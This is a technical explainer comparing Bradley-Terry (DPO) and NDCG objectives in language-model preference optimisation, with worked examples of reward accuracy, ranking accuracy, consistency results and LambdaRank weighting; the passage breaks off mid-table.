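# Bradley-Terry and NDCG objectives in preference optimisation, and why they can disagree on ranking accuracy

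## Pairs, lists and the measures of a good ranking

In preference optimisation, developers take a language model that already writes fluent answers, collect judgements about which answers are better, and train it further to fit those judgements. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two items' scores into a probability that one beats the other. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. A smaller group of methods bases its objective on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from web search that scores a whole ranked list and gives the top positions the most weight.

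A model that fits its preference data well often fails to give the better responses the higher probability. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in theoretical terms that the DPO loss can fall while the model still gives the worse response the higher probability. A method can therefore do better on reward accuracy, which is measured with the score that DPO trains, and still order responses less well by their probability under the model.

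Two choices get mixed up in this literature: the objective and the score used to rank responses. The objective can be the likelihood of pairwise choices or a list metric such as NDCG. The score can be the model's own probability of a response, or that probability relative to the starting model's probability. A method that changes both the objective and the score may well improve, but it will be unclear which change was responsible.

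### Pairs and graded lists

The usual preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two responses and a verdict. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the model writes both responses before tuning begins, and a human rater marks the better one. The prompt is conventionally written x, the preferred response y_w and the other y_l. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for dialogue, holds 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. When several raters judge a pair, the majority decides. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most public datasets have a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict. Training then treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote.

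A list dataset has several responses to each prompt, and each response has a graded label, a number measuring how good it is. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) uses labels between 0 and 1 from a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. People can also supply the labels.

Many preference pairs are drawn from longer lists of responses. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with an automatic ranker, and kept only the highest and the lowest. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs. K responses yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a pairwise method can use every response that a list method uses, but it loses the size of the differences between them. Labels of 0.9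 and 0.1 are reduced to the same "better" and "worse" as labels of 0.9 and 0.85.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to DPO

The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, when one treats it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, and its log-likelihood is therefore a sum:

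log π(y | x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The logarithm is natural, so a gap of one nat between two responses means that one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Each token adds a negative number or zero to the total, so when the two responses in a pair differ in length, the longer one tends to have the lower total. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

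The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers y_w to

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the difference counts, and adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on that fact.

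Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a reward model r to the preference pairs, then tuned the policy to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues combined the two stages into one with DPO.

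1. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form: π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. It makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is far too expensive to compute.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
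3. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one from the other.
4. What remains contains only policy and reference probabilities. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, one can maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices directly.

The quantity β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward, and the difference between the implicit rewards of y_w and y_l is the margin. The DPO loss for a pair is

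L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. At the outset the policy equals the reference model, every margin is zero, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with weight β·σ(−margin). The weight starts at β/2 and fades as the margin grows.

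The margin can be written as β(δ − δ_ref), where δ is the likelihood gap, log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), and δ_ref is the same gap under the reference model. The loss therefore depends on how far the gap has moved from its starting point, not on whether it is positive. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −100 and the other −90, and training changes these to −96 and −92. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.44, but the worse response is still about 55 times as probable as the better one.

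Yang and colleagues call the set of policies with δ below zero but above δ_ref the undesirable solution space. They also work out when even the ideal policy falls in this space. At the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective, δ equals δ_ref plus the true reward difference divided by β. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward difference at log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 perfect training raises δ by 13.9 nats. If the reference model favours the less preferred response by 20 nats, the trained policy will therefore still favour it. A difference of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens is enough to produce a 20-nat gap.

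Yang and colleagues conclude from this that DPO's derivation hides an assumption (that the optimal policy gives preferred responses the higher probability), and that without it DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives. That seems too strong, because the four steps above hold whatever the sign of the gap, and by their own formula the RLHF optimum also ranks the worse response first in these cases. But a low loss does not imply that the policy ranks the responses correctly.

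The same derivation extends to lists. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on down:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σⱼ₌ₖ…K exp(r(x, yⱼ))

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. The partition function cancels again, and Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding DPO loss for ranked lists. That loss is still based on a likelihood, which uses the order of the responses but ignores how far apart their labels are, so training on lists does not by itself mean training on a list metric.

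### NDCG, computed on one list

NDCG does use the size of the labels. Each response contributes a gain, 2^label − 1, which is multiplied by a discount, 1/log₂(position + 1), where position is the response's place when a model's scores sort the list from highest to lowest. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

DCG = Σ (2^label − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

NDCG is this sum divided by its largest possible value, the DCG of the list sorted by label. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang et al., 2013) gives the original reason for the discount, which is that users are less likely to look at a document the lower it is on a results page. The analogy with a chatbot is loose, since its user normally sees one response, not a list. But the idea still carries over that confusing the two best responses should lower the score more than confusing the two worst.

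In this example, five responses have labels 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The discounts for positions 1 to 5 are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387. The table gives each response's contribution when the scores sort the list correctly and when they sort it in reverse order. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Label | Gain | Contribution, right order | Contribution, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 (position 1) | 0.387 (position 5) |
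| 0.8 | 0.741 | 0.468 (position 2) | 0.319 (position 4) |
| 0.6 | 0.516 | 0.258 (position 3) | 0.258 (position 3) |
| 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.138 (position 4) | 0.202 (position 2) |
| 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.058 (position 5) | 0.149 (position 1) |
| DCG | | 1.921 | 1.314 |

The right order has an NDCG of 1. The reversed order, in which all ten pairs are wrong, has 1.314/1.921, or 0.68. No ordering of this list scores lower, so its NDCG can only range from 0.68 to 1. The range narrows as the labels get closer together. With labels of 1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the reversed list scores 0.93, whereas with whole-number grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 it scores 0.51. A reader who does not know the labels therefore cannot tell much from an NDCG of 0.9.

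Long lists also compress the scale. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, NDCG with the logarithmic discount tends to 1 for every ranking function, good or bad. The discount falls so slowly that position 1,000 still carries a tenth of the weight of position 1. But they also prove, under a smoothness condition, that two substantially different ranking functions get different NDCG values, and that the same function scores higher on almost all large datasets. In preference optimisation, where lists usually have fewer than ten responses, it is therefore better to compare models' NDCG values on the same lists and give little weight to the absolute figure.

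Training on NDCG directly runs into a different obstacle, because NDCG depends on the scores only through the order they produce. Zhao and colleagues plot a case with the labels above, where the scores of the last four responses are fixed at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the score of the best response varies. NDCG is 1 when that score is above 0.8, 0.95 between 0.6 and 0.8, 0.92 between 0.4 and 0.6, 0.89 between 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.87 below 0.2, where the best response is in last place. The slope is zero within each range and undefined at the jumps between them. Gradient descent uses the slope to decide how to change the model's parameters, so it can't improve the order here, even when the order is badly wrong.

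The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the metric during training. A loss is consistent with a measure if whatever minimises the loss also does as well as possible on the measure. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier theoretical results, which show that no convex loss is consistent in general with a count of misordered pairs and that consistent surrogates exist for NDCG. DPO's logistic loss is convex in the scores, so the negative result covers it, except to the extent that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and a single score per response generates the raters' choices.

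### What each measure ranks

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, which means that the likelihood gap δ is greater than δ_ref. It measures whether training moved a pair in the right direction, but not the final value of δ or the size of the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares several variants of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The most accurate variant on held-out pairs beat the nearest baseline by about eight percentage points, but another variant's margins correlated better with the differences between graded labels.

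Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the other. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practical of the two measures because a deployed model samples its responses from π, without using the ratio π/π_ref. A long preferred response can have a lower likelihood than a short one merely because it has more tokens, so they also report a version that divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, though there is no known way to sample from that normalised score. For a dataset with four responses per prompt, they count a list as correct only if the whole order is correct. A random order has a 1 in 24 chance of this, so the figures for lists are not directly comparable with those for pairs. They use ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work and do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.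 *AMaPO* (2025), which presents a later method of the DPO family, uses ranking accuracy as its primary metric.

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can put two methods in opposite order, as an example with four invented pairs shows. Suppose the reference model's gaps are −5, −5, +5 and +5 nats, so it ranks two pairs correctly and two incorrectly. Method A moves every gap up by 1. All four margins are positive, so its reward accuracy is 100 per cent, but the gaps are now −4, −4, +6 and +6, and its ranking accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as the reference model's. Method B moves the two incorrect pairs up by 6 (Zhao and colleagues call each of these a successful rank flip) and the other two down by 1. The gaps become +1, +1, +4 and +4, so its ranking accuracy is 100 per cent, but its reward accuracy is only 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that real DPO training closely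 resembles method A.

Unlike the two accuracies, which rank responses, win rate ranks models. It measures how often a human or machine judge prefers a model's newly written responses to an opponent's. The opponent differs from paper to paper. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries with human-written ones. Meng and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical queries and an older GPT-4 as the opponent. Zhao and colleagues mostly used the model they started training from, a much weaker opponent, which makes their percentages look higher regardless of the method.

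The judge also adds noise. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, people preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47 per cent of the time with one prompt and 54 per cent with another that also asked for concision, enough to change which method wins. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 67 to 70 per cent of these comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another on 65 per cent, so GPT-4 was not obviously less reliable than the human raters.

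Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both measured on responses already in a dataset, many of which the trained model might never write. A model could therefore misorder many of these responses and still produce good answers. Win rate avoids this limitation because it is measured on responses the model generates.

NDCG can be compared with these measures once we specify the score that sorts the list. Zhao and colleagues sort by the implicit reward, which DPO also uses. An NDCG of 1 on that score means that, relative to the reference model, training raised the likelihood of each response more than that of any worse one. Sorting by the policy's own likelihoods can still give a different order.

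## Small worked lists on which the two objectives disagree

On a short list, one can calculate both the pairwise loss and NDCG by hand. In each of the three cases below, both objectives use the same responses and grades, and one score per response sets the order, so any disagreement comes from the objective. The scores could be implicit rewards, as in DPO, or any other numbers a model assigns to its responses. The pairwise loss is the average of −log σ(margin) over every pair in the list. NDCG uses the same gain, 2^grade − 1, and logarithmic discount as before.

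### A low loss with the wrong order

Three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, have grades of 2, 1 and 0. One model scores them 2, 2.1 and −2, which puts the second-best response narrowly in first place. Another model scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which puts them in the right order with small gaps.

| Pair | Margin, first model | Loss | Margin, second model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
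| y₁ over y₃ | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| y₂ over y₃ | 4.1 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Mean loss | | 0.260 | | 0.629 |
| NDCG | | 0.797 | | 1 |

The gains are 3, 1 and 0, so the first model's DCG is 1 + 3 × 0.631 = 2.893, against a best possible 3.631. Its pairwise loss is still less than half the second model's. The two easy pairs have such large margins that they add almost nothing to the total, and the misordered pair adds only 0.1 more loss than it does in the second model, which orders it correctly by a small margin.

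Zhao and colleagues use a milder example to argue that DPO cannot guarantee a correct list. For a single pair, a loss of log 2 (0.693) or less means that the order is right. They take three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, listed from best to worst, with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The pairwise margins are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the mean loss is 0.662, which is below log 2 even though y₃ scores higher than y₂. A correctly ordered list with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0 has a higher mean loss, 0.673.

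The example shows that a mean loss below log 2 does not guarantee a correctly ordered list, but a mean below (log 2)/n, where n is the number of pairs, does. A misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, so even one would bring the mean to at least (log 2)/n. For three responses, which form three pairs, the threshold is 0.231, just under the first model's 0.260. For eight responses, which form 28 pairs, it is 0.025.

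The two objectives can disagree even when each prompt has only two responses. NDCG is then 1 for the right order and lower for the wrong one, by an amount that depends on the grades. The wrong order scores 0.68 for labels of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.98 for labels of 0.9 and 0.85. If the dataset records only which response won, every error lowers NDCG by the same amount, so maximising average NDCG means minimising the number of misordered pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss instead varies smoothly with the margin. Three prompts with margins of 5, 5 and −0.1 have a mean loss of 0.25 and one error, whereas three prompts with margins of 0.1 have a mean loss of 0.64 and no errors.

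The first model's scores imply that raters would choose y₁ over y₃ 98 per cent of the time, while the second model's imply 55 per cent. If raters hardly ever choose y₃, the first model predicts their choices much better, and its low loss reflects this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also distinguish between estimating probabilities and ordering responses. The Bradley-Terry loss aims to get both right, which they call potentially the harder problem, but a developer who only wants to pick the best response needs only the order.

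Further training would remove the first model's mistake. Nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the misordered pair, and if the scores can move freely, one gradient step of size 0.3 puts y₁ back in front. NDCG has zero gradient at that point.

### More pairs right, or the best response first

Another list has four responses with grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. Order P swaps only the two best responses. Order Q keeps the best response first but reverses the other three.

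| Position | Discount | Order P | Order Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | y₂: 3.000 | y₁: 7.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | y₁: 4.417 | y₄: 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | y₃: 0.500 | y₃: 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.431 | y₄: 0 | y₂: 1.292 |
| DCG | | 7.917 | 8.792 |
| NDCG | | 0.843 | 0.936 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The best possible DCG is 9.393. Swapping the top two responses lowers it by (7 − 3) × (1 − 0.631) = 1.48. Order Q's three errors together lower it by only 0.60, because y₃ stays in place, y₄ has zero gain, and y₂ drops between two positions whose discounts differ by only 0.20.

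The pairwise loss depends on the scores as well as the order. If both models give the four positions scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the mean loss is 0.37 for order P and 0.87 for order Q, so the loss and the count of correct pairs both rank P above Q.

Which order scores higher on NDCG here depends on the gain function. If the gain is simply the grade, order P scores 0.923 and order Q 0.916, and the disagreement disappears. With the usual gain but labels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, closer to the range that Zhao and colleagues use, order Q again scores higher, by 0.92 to 0.90. The disagreement therefore requires both the discount and a gain function that gives more weight to the step from good to best than to the step from bad to mediocre. Whoever sets up the metric chooses that function.

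Order Q is clearly better if a user will see only the top response. But a language model samples its responses, so it does not always return the most probable one. Suppose the scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 were log-likelihoods, up to a constant, and the model chose among these four responses in proportion to their probability. The average grade would be 2.09 under order P and 2.08 under order Q, but order Q would produce the worst response 24 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for order P. The pairwise loss therefore gives the better ranking for a developer who worries mainly about bad answers.

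### A divided group of raters

In the first two cases, the correct order is optimal under both objectives, and they differ only in which mistakes they penalise more. In the third case, the two objectives have different optimal orders, and no amount of data or training removes that difference.

Every rater gives response A a grade of 0.5. Response B, perhaps a very technical answer, gets 0.45 from 60 per cent of raters and 1.0 from the other 40 per cent. Each rater chooses the response they graded higher, so A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this win rate exactly by scoring A log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B. More comparisons only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

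To find the expected NDCG of each order, take the two groups of raters separately.

| | NDCG for the 60% | NDCG for the 40% | Expected NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1 | 0.829 | 0.931 |
| B first | 0.972 | 1 | 0.983 |

A randomly chosen rater will probably prefer A, but B has the higher average grade, 0.67 against 0.5. Ranking B first is a small error for the majority, who see little difference between the two responses, while ranking A first is a large error for the minority.

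B still comes first if the gain is changed to equal the grade. But the result depends on how highly the minority grades B. If they had given it 0.58 or less, expected NDCG would also have put A first. The average grades of A and B are equal when the minority gives B 0.575, so NDCG follows the average closely here. The result also assumes that a grade of 1.0 means the same from every rater. If some raters simply give high grades, the majority's choice may be the better guide.

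### When both objectives lead to the same order

The two objectives agree if three conditions all hold. First, raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a fixed true score for each response. Second, the NDCG gains rise with that true score. Third, the model can give any response any score and has enough data and training to reach the optimum.

Suppose raters prefer one response to another with probability p and the model predicts q. The expected loss, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is lowest when q = p. Under the first condition, only the true scores, shifted by any constant, achieve this on every pair. An unrestricted model trained on the pairwise loss therefore sorts responses by true score.

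For NDCG, each response's normalised gain is its gain divided by the list's best possible DCG, averaged over judgements. Expected NDCG is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the discount for its position. The discounts fall from top to bottom, so the best order runs from the largest average to the smallest. If the gains rise with the true score, this is again the order of the true scores.

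Sun and colleagues prove part of this for reward models. They show that, with enough comparisons, the scores a neural network computes from a numerical representation of the prompt and response approach the true rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward is smooth and that training nearly minimises the loss. It does not cover a language model trained with DPO, whose scores are ratios of probabilities.

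Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model, an older model with a slightly different probability curve.

Cases 1 and 2 both fail the third condition, since neither model in either case has reached the optimum. This matters in practice because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving one list can disturb another, and developers often stop after a single pass through the data. When training stops short of the optimum, the choice of objective determines which errors remain.

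Case 3 can satisfy the first and third conditions but fails the second. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, so we can't detect a problem from the comparisons. Yet A has the higher Bradley-Terry score while B has the higher average gain, 0.62 against 0.41. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's reward as a probability distribution and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. Unlike a single score, a distribution could show that raters are split over B.

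Case 3 cannot occur in the data that Zhao and colleagues use to compare NDCG training with DPO. Their reward model assigns each response one fixed label, and the labels determine the pairs, so both objectives have the same ideal order. Any difference in ranking in their results must come from how training approaches that order, as in the first two cases.

### When no single score explains the choices

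The first condition can also fail, a problem studied in research on the consistency of ranking losses. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) ask which surrogate losses are consistent with a count of misordered pairs, with each pair weighted by its importance. Finding the best order by that measure is NP-hard in general, because preferences can form cycles (raters may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a). Most convex losses can be minimised efficiently, so they cannot solve the problem in every case unless P = NP.

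More surprisingly, they prove that a loss that sums a convex function of the margins, as DPO's logistic loss does, can lead to the wrong order even when the data contains no cycles. This can happen even in datasets they call low-noise, where the direct evidence for ranking i above k is at least as strong as the evidence along any chain from i through j to k.

One of their proofs uses four comparison frequencies. Response 1 beats response 2 in 25 per cent of all comparisons and beats response 3 in 50 per cent, while 3 beats 1 in 24 per cent and 2 beats 3 in 1 per cent. The order 1, 2, 3 contradicts only the 24 per cent, and no other order does better. But the Bradley-Terry fit gives responses 1, 2 and 3 scores of about 0.79, −2.47 and 0, so it orders them 1, 3, 2 and contradicts 25 per cent of comparisons.

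This happens because response 2 never beats response 1, whereas response 3 beats it in about a third of their comparisons. In the fit, this counts as strong evidence that 3 is better than 2, and it outweighs the few direct comparisons between them. That inference is sensible under a Bradley-Terry model and is an error only if one takes the direct comparisons at face value. It loses only one percentage point here.

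Duchi and colleagues propose a linear loss that is consistent on low-noise data. Minimising it sorts responses by their weighted wins minus weighted losses, and a penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. In the example, the net wins are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the order 1, 2, 3.

They also tested three losses on 100,000 film ratings, weighting each pair by the difference between its ratings. With 160,000 training pairs, the average weighted error on unseen pairs was 0.461 for the linear loss and 0.474 for both the logistic and hinge losses. The linear loss had the lowest average error at every training size they tried, but only by about 3 per cent. A later paper, *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*, objects that pairwise methods work well in practice and that the negative result may depend on assumptions about the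 data. The small gap in the film experiment fits that objection.

NDCG is easier to handle in theory because graded labels reduce the problem to computing one average per response and sorting by those averages. A badly chosen surrogate loss can still produce the wrong order. *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) finds that several common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG. It also shows how to repair them, and the repaired versions ranked better in its experiments. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) proposes a convex loss that bounds NDCG and is consistent with it in settings common in web search.

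Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss works in general for Average Precision or Expected Reciprocal Rank, two other measures of search quality. The results for NDCG therefore do not apply to every measure that emphasises the top of a list.

A consistent method need not be listwise either. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Usunier and Calauzènes) shows that if any convex method is consistent with a ranking measure, so is a regression-based one. For NDCG, one can predict each response's average normalised gain and sort by the predictions. In case 3 these averages are 0.52 for A and 0.66 for B, so sorting by them puts B first, which is the order with the higher average NDCG, without training on NDCG.

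Predicting grades can also help with pairwise choices. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, reducing the squared error of the predicted scores also lowers an upper bound on pairwise errors.

### Order consistency and the majority

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need the Bradley-Terry loss if it orders responses correctly. They define order consistency as the probability that the model's ordering of a pair agrees with the annotation. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves the correct order, which they say is enough for uses such as sampling several responses and keeping the best. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without using the other response as input, and use the classifier's output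 as the score.

Agreement with annotators is useful only if annotators are mostly right. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often as the difference in true reward grows. In case 3, this assumption fails if the true reward is the average grade, because B is better but annotators pick it only 40 per cent of the time. The classifier would give A a 60 per cent chance of winning and B 40 per cent, so it would rank A above B, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and replacing one order-consistent loss with another would not change that ranking.

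Their guarantee is roughly that a model which nearly always agrees with the annotations will usually agree with the true order, but it also requires very accurate annotations. At one setting of its constants, the model must agree with 99.5 per cent of the annotations, and annotators must be right at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly all pairs. The guarantee then ensures the right order for at most 70 per cent of pairs. In their numerical illustrations, annotators label between 67 and 84 per cent of pairs correctly. No model could reach 99.5 per cent agreement with such noisy labels on new pairs, so the guarantee would not apply at this setting.

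### How much a mixed group can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly pairwise methods can serve a group whose members want different things. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the best achievable average utility.

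In Gölz and colleagues' model, users are less decisive than the raters in case 3. A user prefers one response to another with probability σ(b × difference in utility), where b measures how sharply people tell responses apart. (They write b as β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β.) This noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their choices contain some information about strength of feeling. If the grades in case 3 are utilities and b is 5, the majority choose A only 56 per cent of the time, while the minority choose B 92 per cent of the time. Overall, B wins 63 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model and NDCG both rank B first. The Bradley-Terry model ranks A first only when b is above about 32. At that value, the majority choose A, which they prefer by 0.05, five times out of six.

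Noise does not solve the problem completely. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

which is about 2.5 when b is 5. Their proof uses a minority with strong feelings and a majority that hardly cares. Suppose 20 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, and the others have a utility of 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. With b at 5, a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other response. Its average utility, however, is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others. If every comparison comes out even, no method can tell which response is a, however many users it asks.

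RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have higher distortion than the minimum. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, known in voting theory as the Borda score. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, about 6.4 when b is 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in b.

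This happens because the share of comparisons a response wins depends on its opponents. Suppose there are three responses, a, b₁ and c, with b again at 5. A minority of 3 per cent has a utility of 1 for b₁ and 0 for the other two, while the majority has 0.2 for a, 0 for b₁ and 1 for c. Response b₁ beats c 3.6 per cent of the time, and a beats c 3.2 per cent of the time. If c is 150 times as common in the comparisons as either of the others, the comparisons with c outweigh those between a and b₁, and b₁ gets a higher score than a. Yet a beats b₁ in 71 per cent of their direct comparisons, and its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for b₁.

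This does little harm if the policy can move to c, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never produces c and the policy must stay close to that model, the choice is effectively between a and b₁, and training favours b₁. Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, always achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time, on average.

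These worst cases do not show that typical preference data has such divisions. They also do not show that NDCG would do better, since the paper compares methods that use only choices. NDCG has an advantage in case 3 because it uses grades, which contain information that the choices lack.

A pairwise loss can also use that information. If each comparison in case 3 is weighted by the difference in grades, A's wins have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and B's have 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with these weights gives A a 13 per cent chance of winning, so it ranks B first, as NDCG does.

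## From web search to LiPO: weighting each pair by its effect on NDCG

Weighting a pair of responses by the difference in their grades ignores their positions in the list. Search engineers found a way to account for position long before DPO, and a group at Google later applied it to language models.

### Fewer wrong pairs and a worse top

RankNet (Burges et al., 2005) trains a model to score each web page for a query. When page i has a better label than page j, the loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))). This equals −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), the Bradley-Terry loss, so RankNet and DPO use the same loss for each pair but differ in where the scores come from.

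*From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives an example of how this loss can mislead. Each page in a list is either relevant or irrelevant, and 13 pairs are in the wrong order. Moving the top page down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces the number of wrong pairs to 11. These counts fit a list with two relevant pages, at positions 1 and 15, where the lower one has 13 irrelevant pages above it. After the move, the relevant pages are at position 4, with three irrelevant pages above it, and position 10, with eight.

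The list now has fewer wrongly ordered pairs, but a user must get past three irrelevant pages to reach a relevant one, and NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

RankNet's next update from there would also emphasise the wrong page. The lower page is in eight wrongly ordered pairs and the upper page is in three, so when the score gaps are large, RankNet pushes the lower page up more strongly. But moving the upper page from position 4 to position 1 would add 0.57 to the DCG, while moving the lower page up three places would add only 0.04.

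### LambdaRank

NDCG has no useful gradient. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) introduced LambdaRank, which gets around this by specifying the gradient directly instead of deriving it from a loss.

1. The model scores every item, and the scores sort the list.
2. For each pair with different labels, one calculates how much NDCG would change if the two items swapped places and everything else stayed put.
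3. The size of that change multiplies the pair's ordinary RankNet gradient, which pushes the better item up and the worse one down by the same amount.
4. Each item's pushes add up to a single number, its lambda, and the model's parameters change accordingly.

The earlier list of four responses shows what the weights do. Order P swaps the two best responses, while order Q keeps the best one first and reverses the other three. The positions again have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A pair's weight is the change in NDCG from swapping its two responses, and its pull is that weight times σ(−margin), the size of the pair's gradient before weighting.

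| Pair | Weight, order P | Pull, order P | Weight, order Q | Pull, order Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 0.157 | 0.115 (wrong order) | 0.242 | 0.011 |
| y₁ over y₃ | 0.084 | 0.022 | 0.319 | 0.038 |
| y₁ over y₄ | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.275 | 0.074 |
| y₂ over y₃ | 0.106 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.011 (wrong order) |
| y₂ over y₄ | 0.182 | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.056 (wrong order) |
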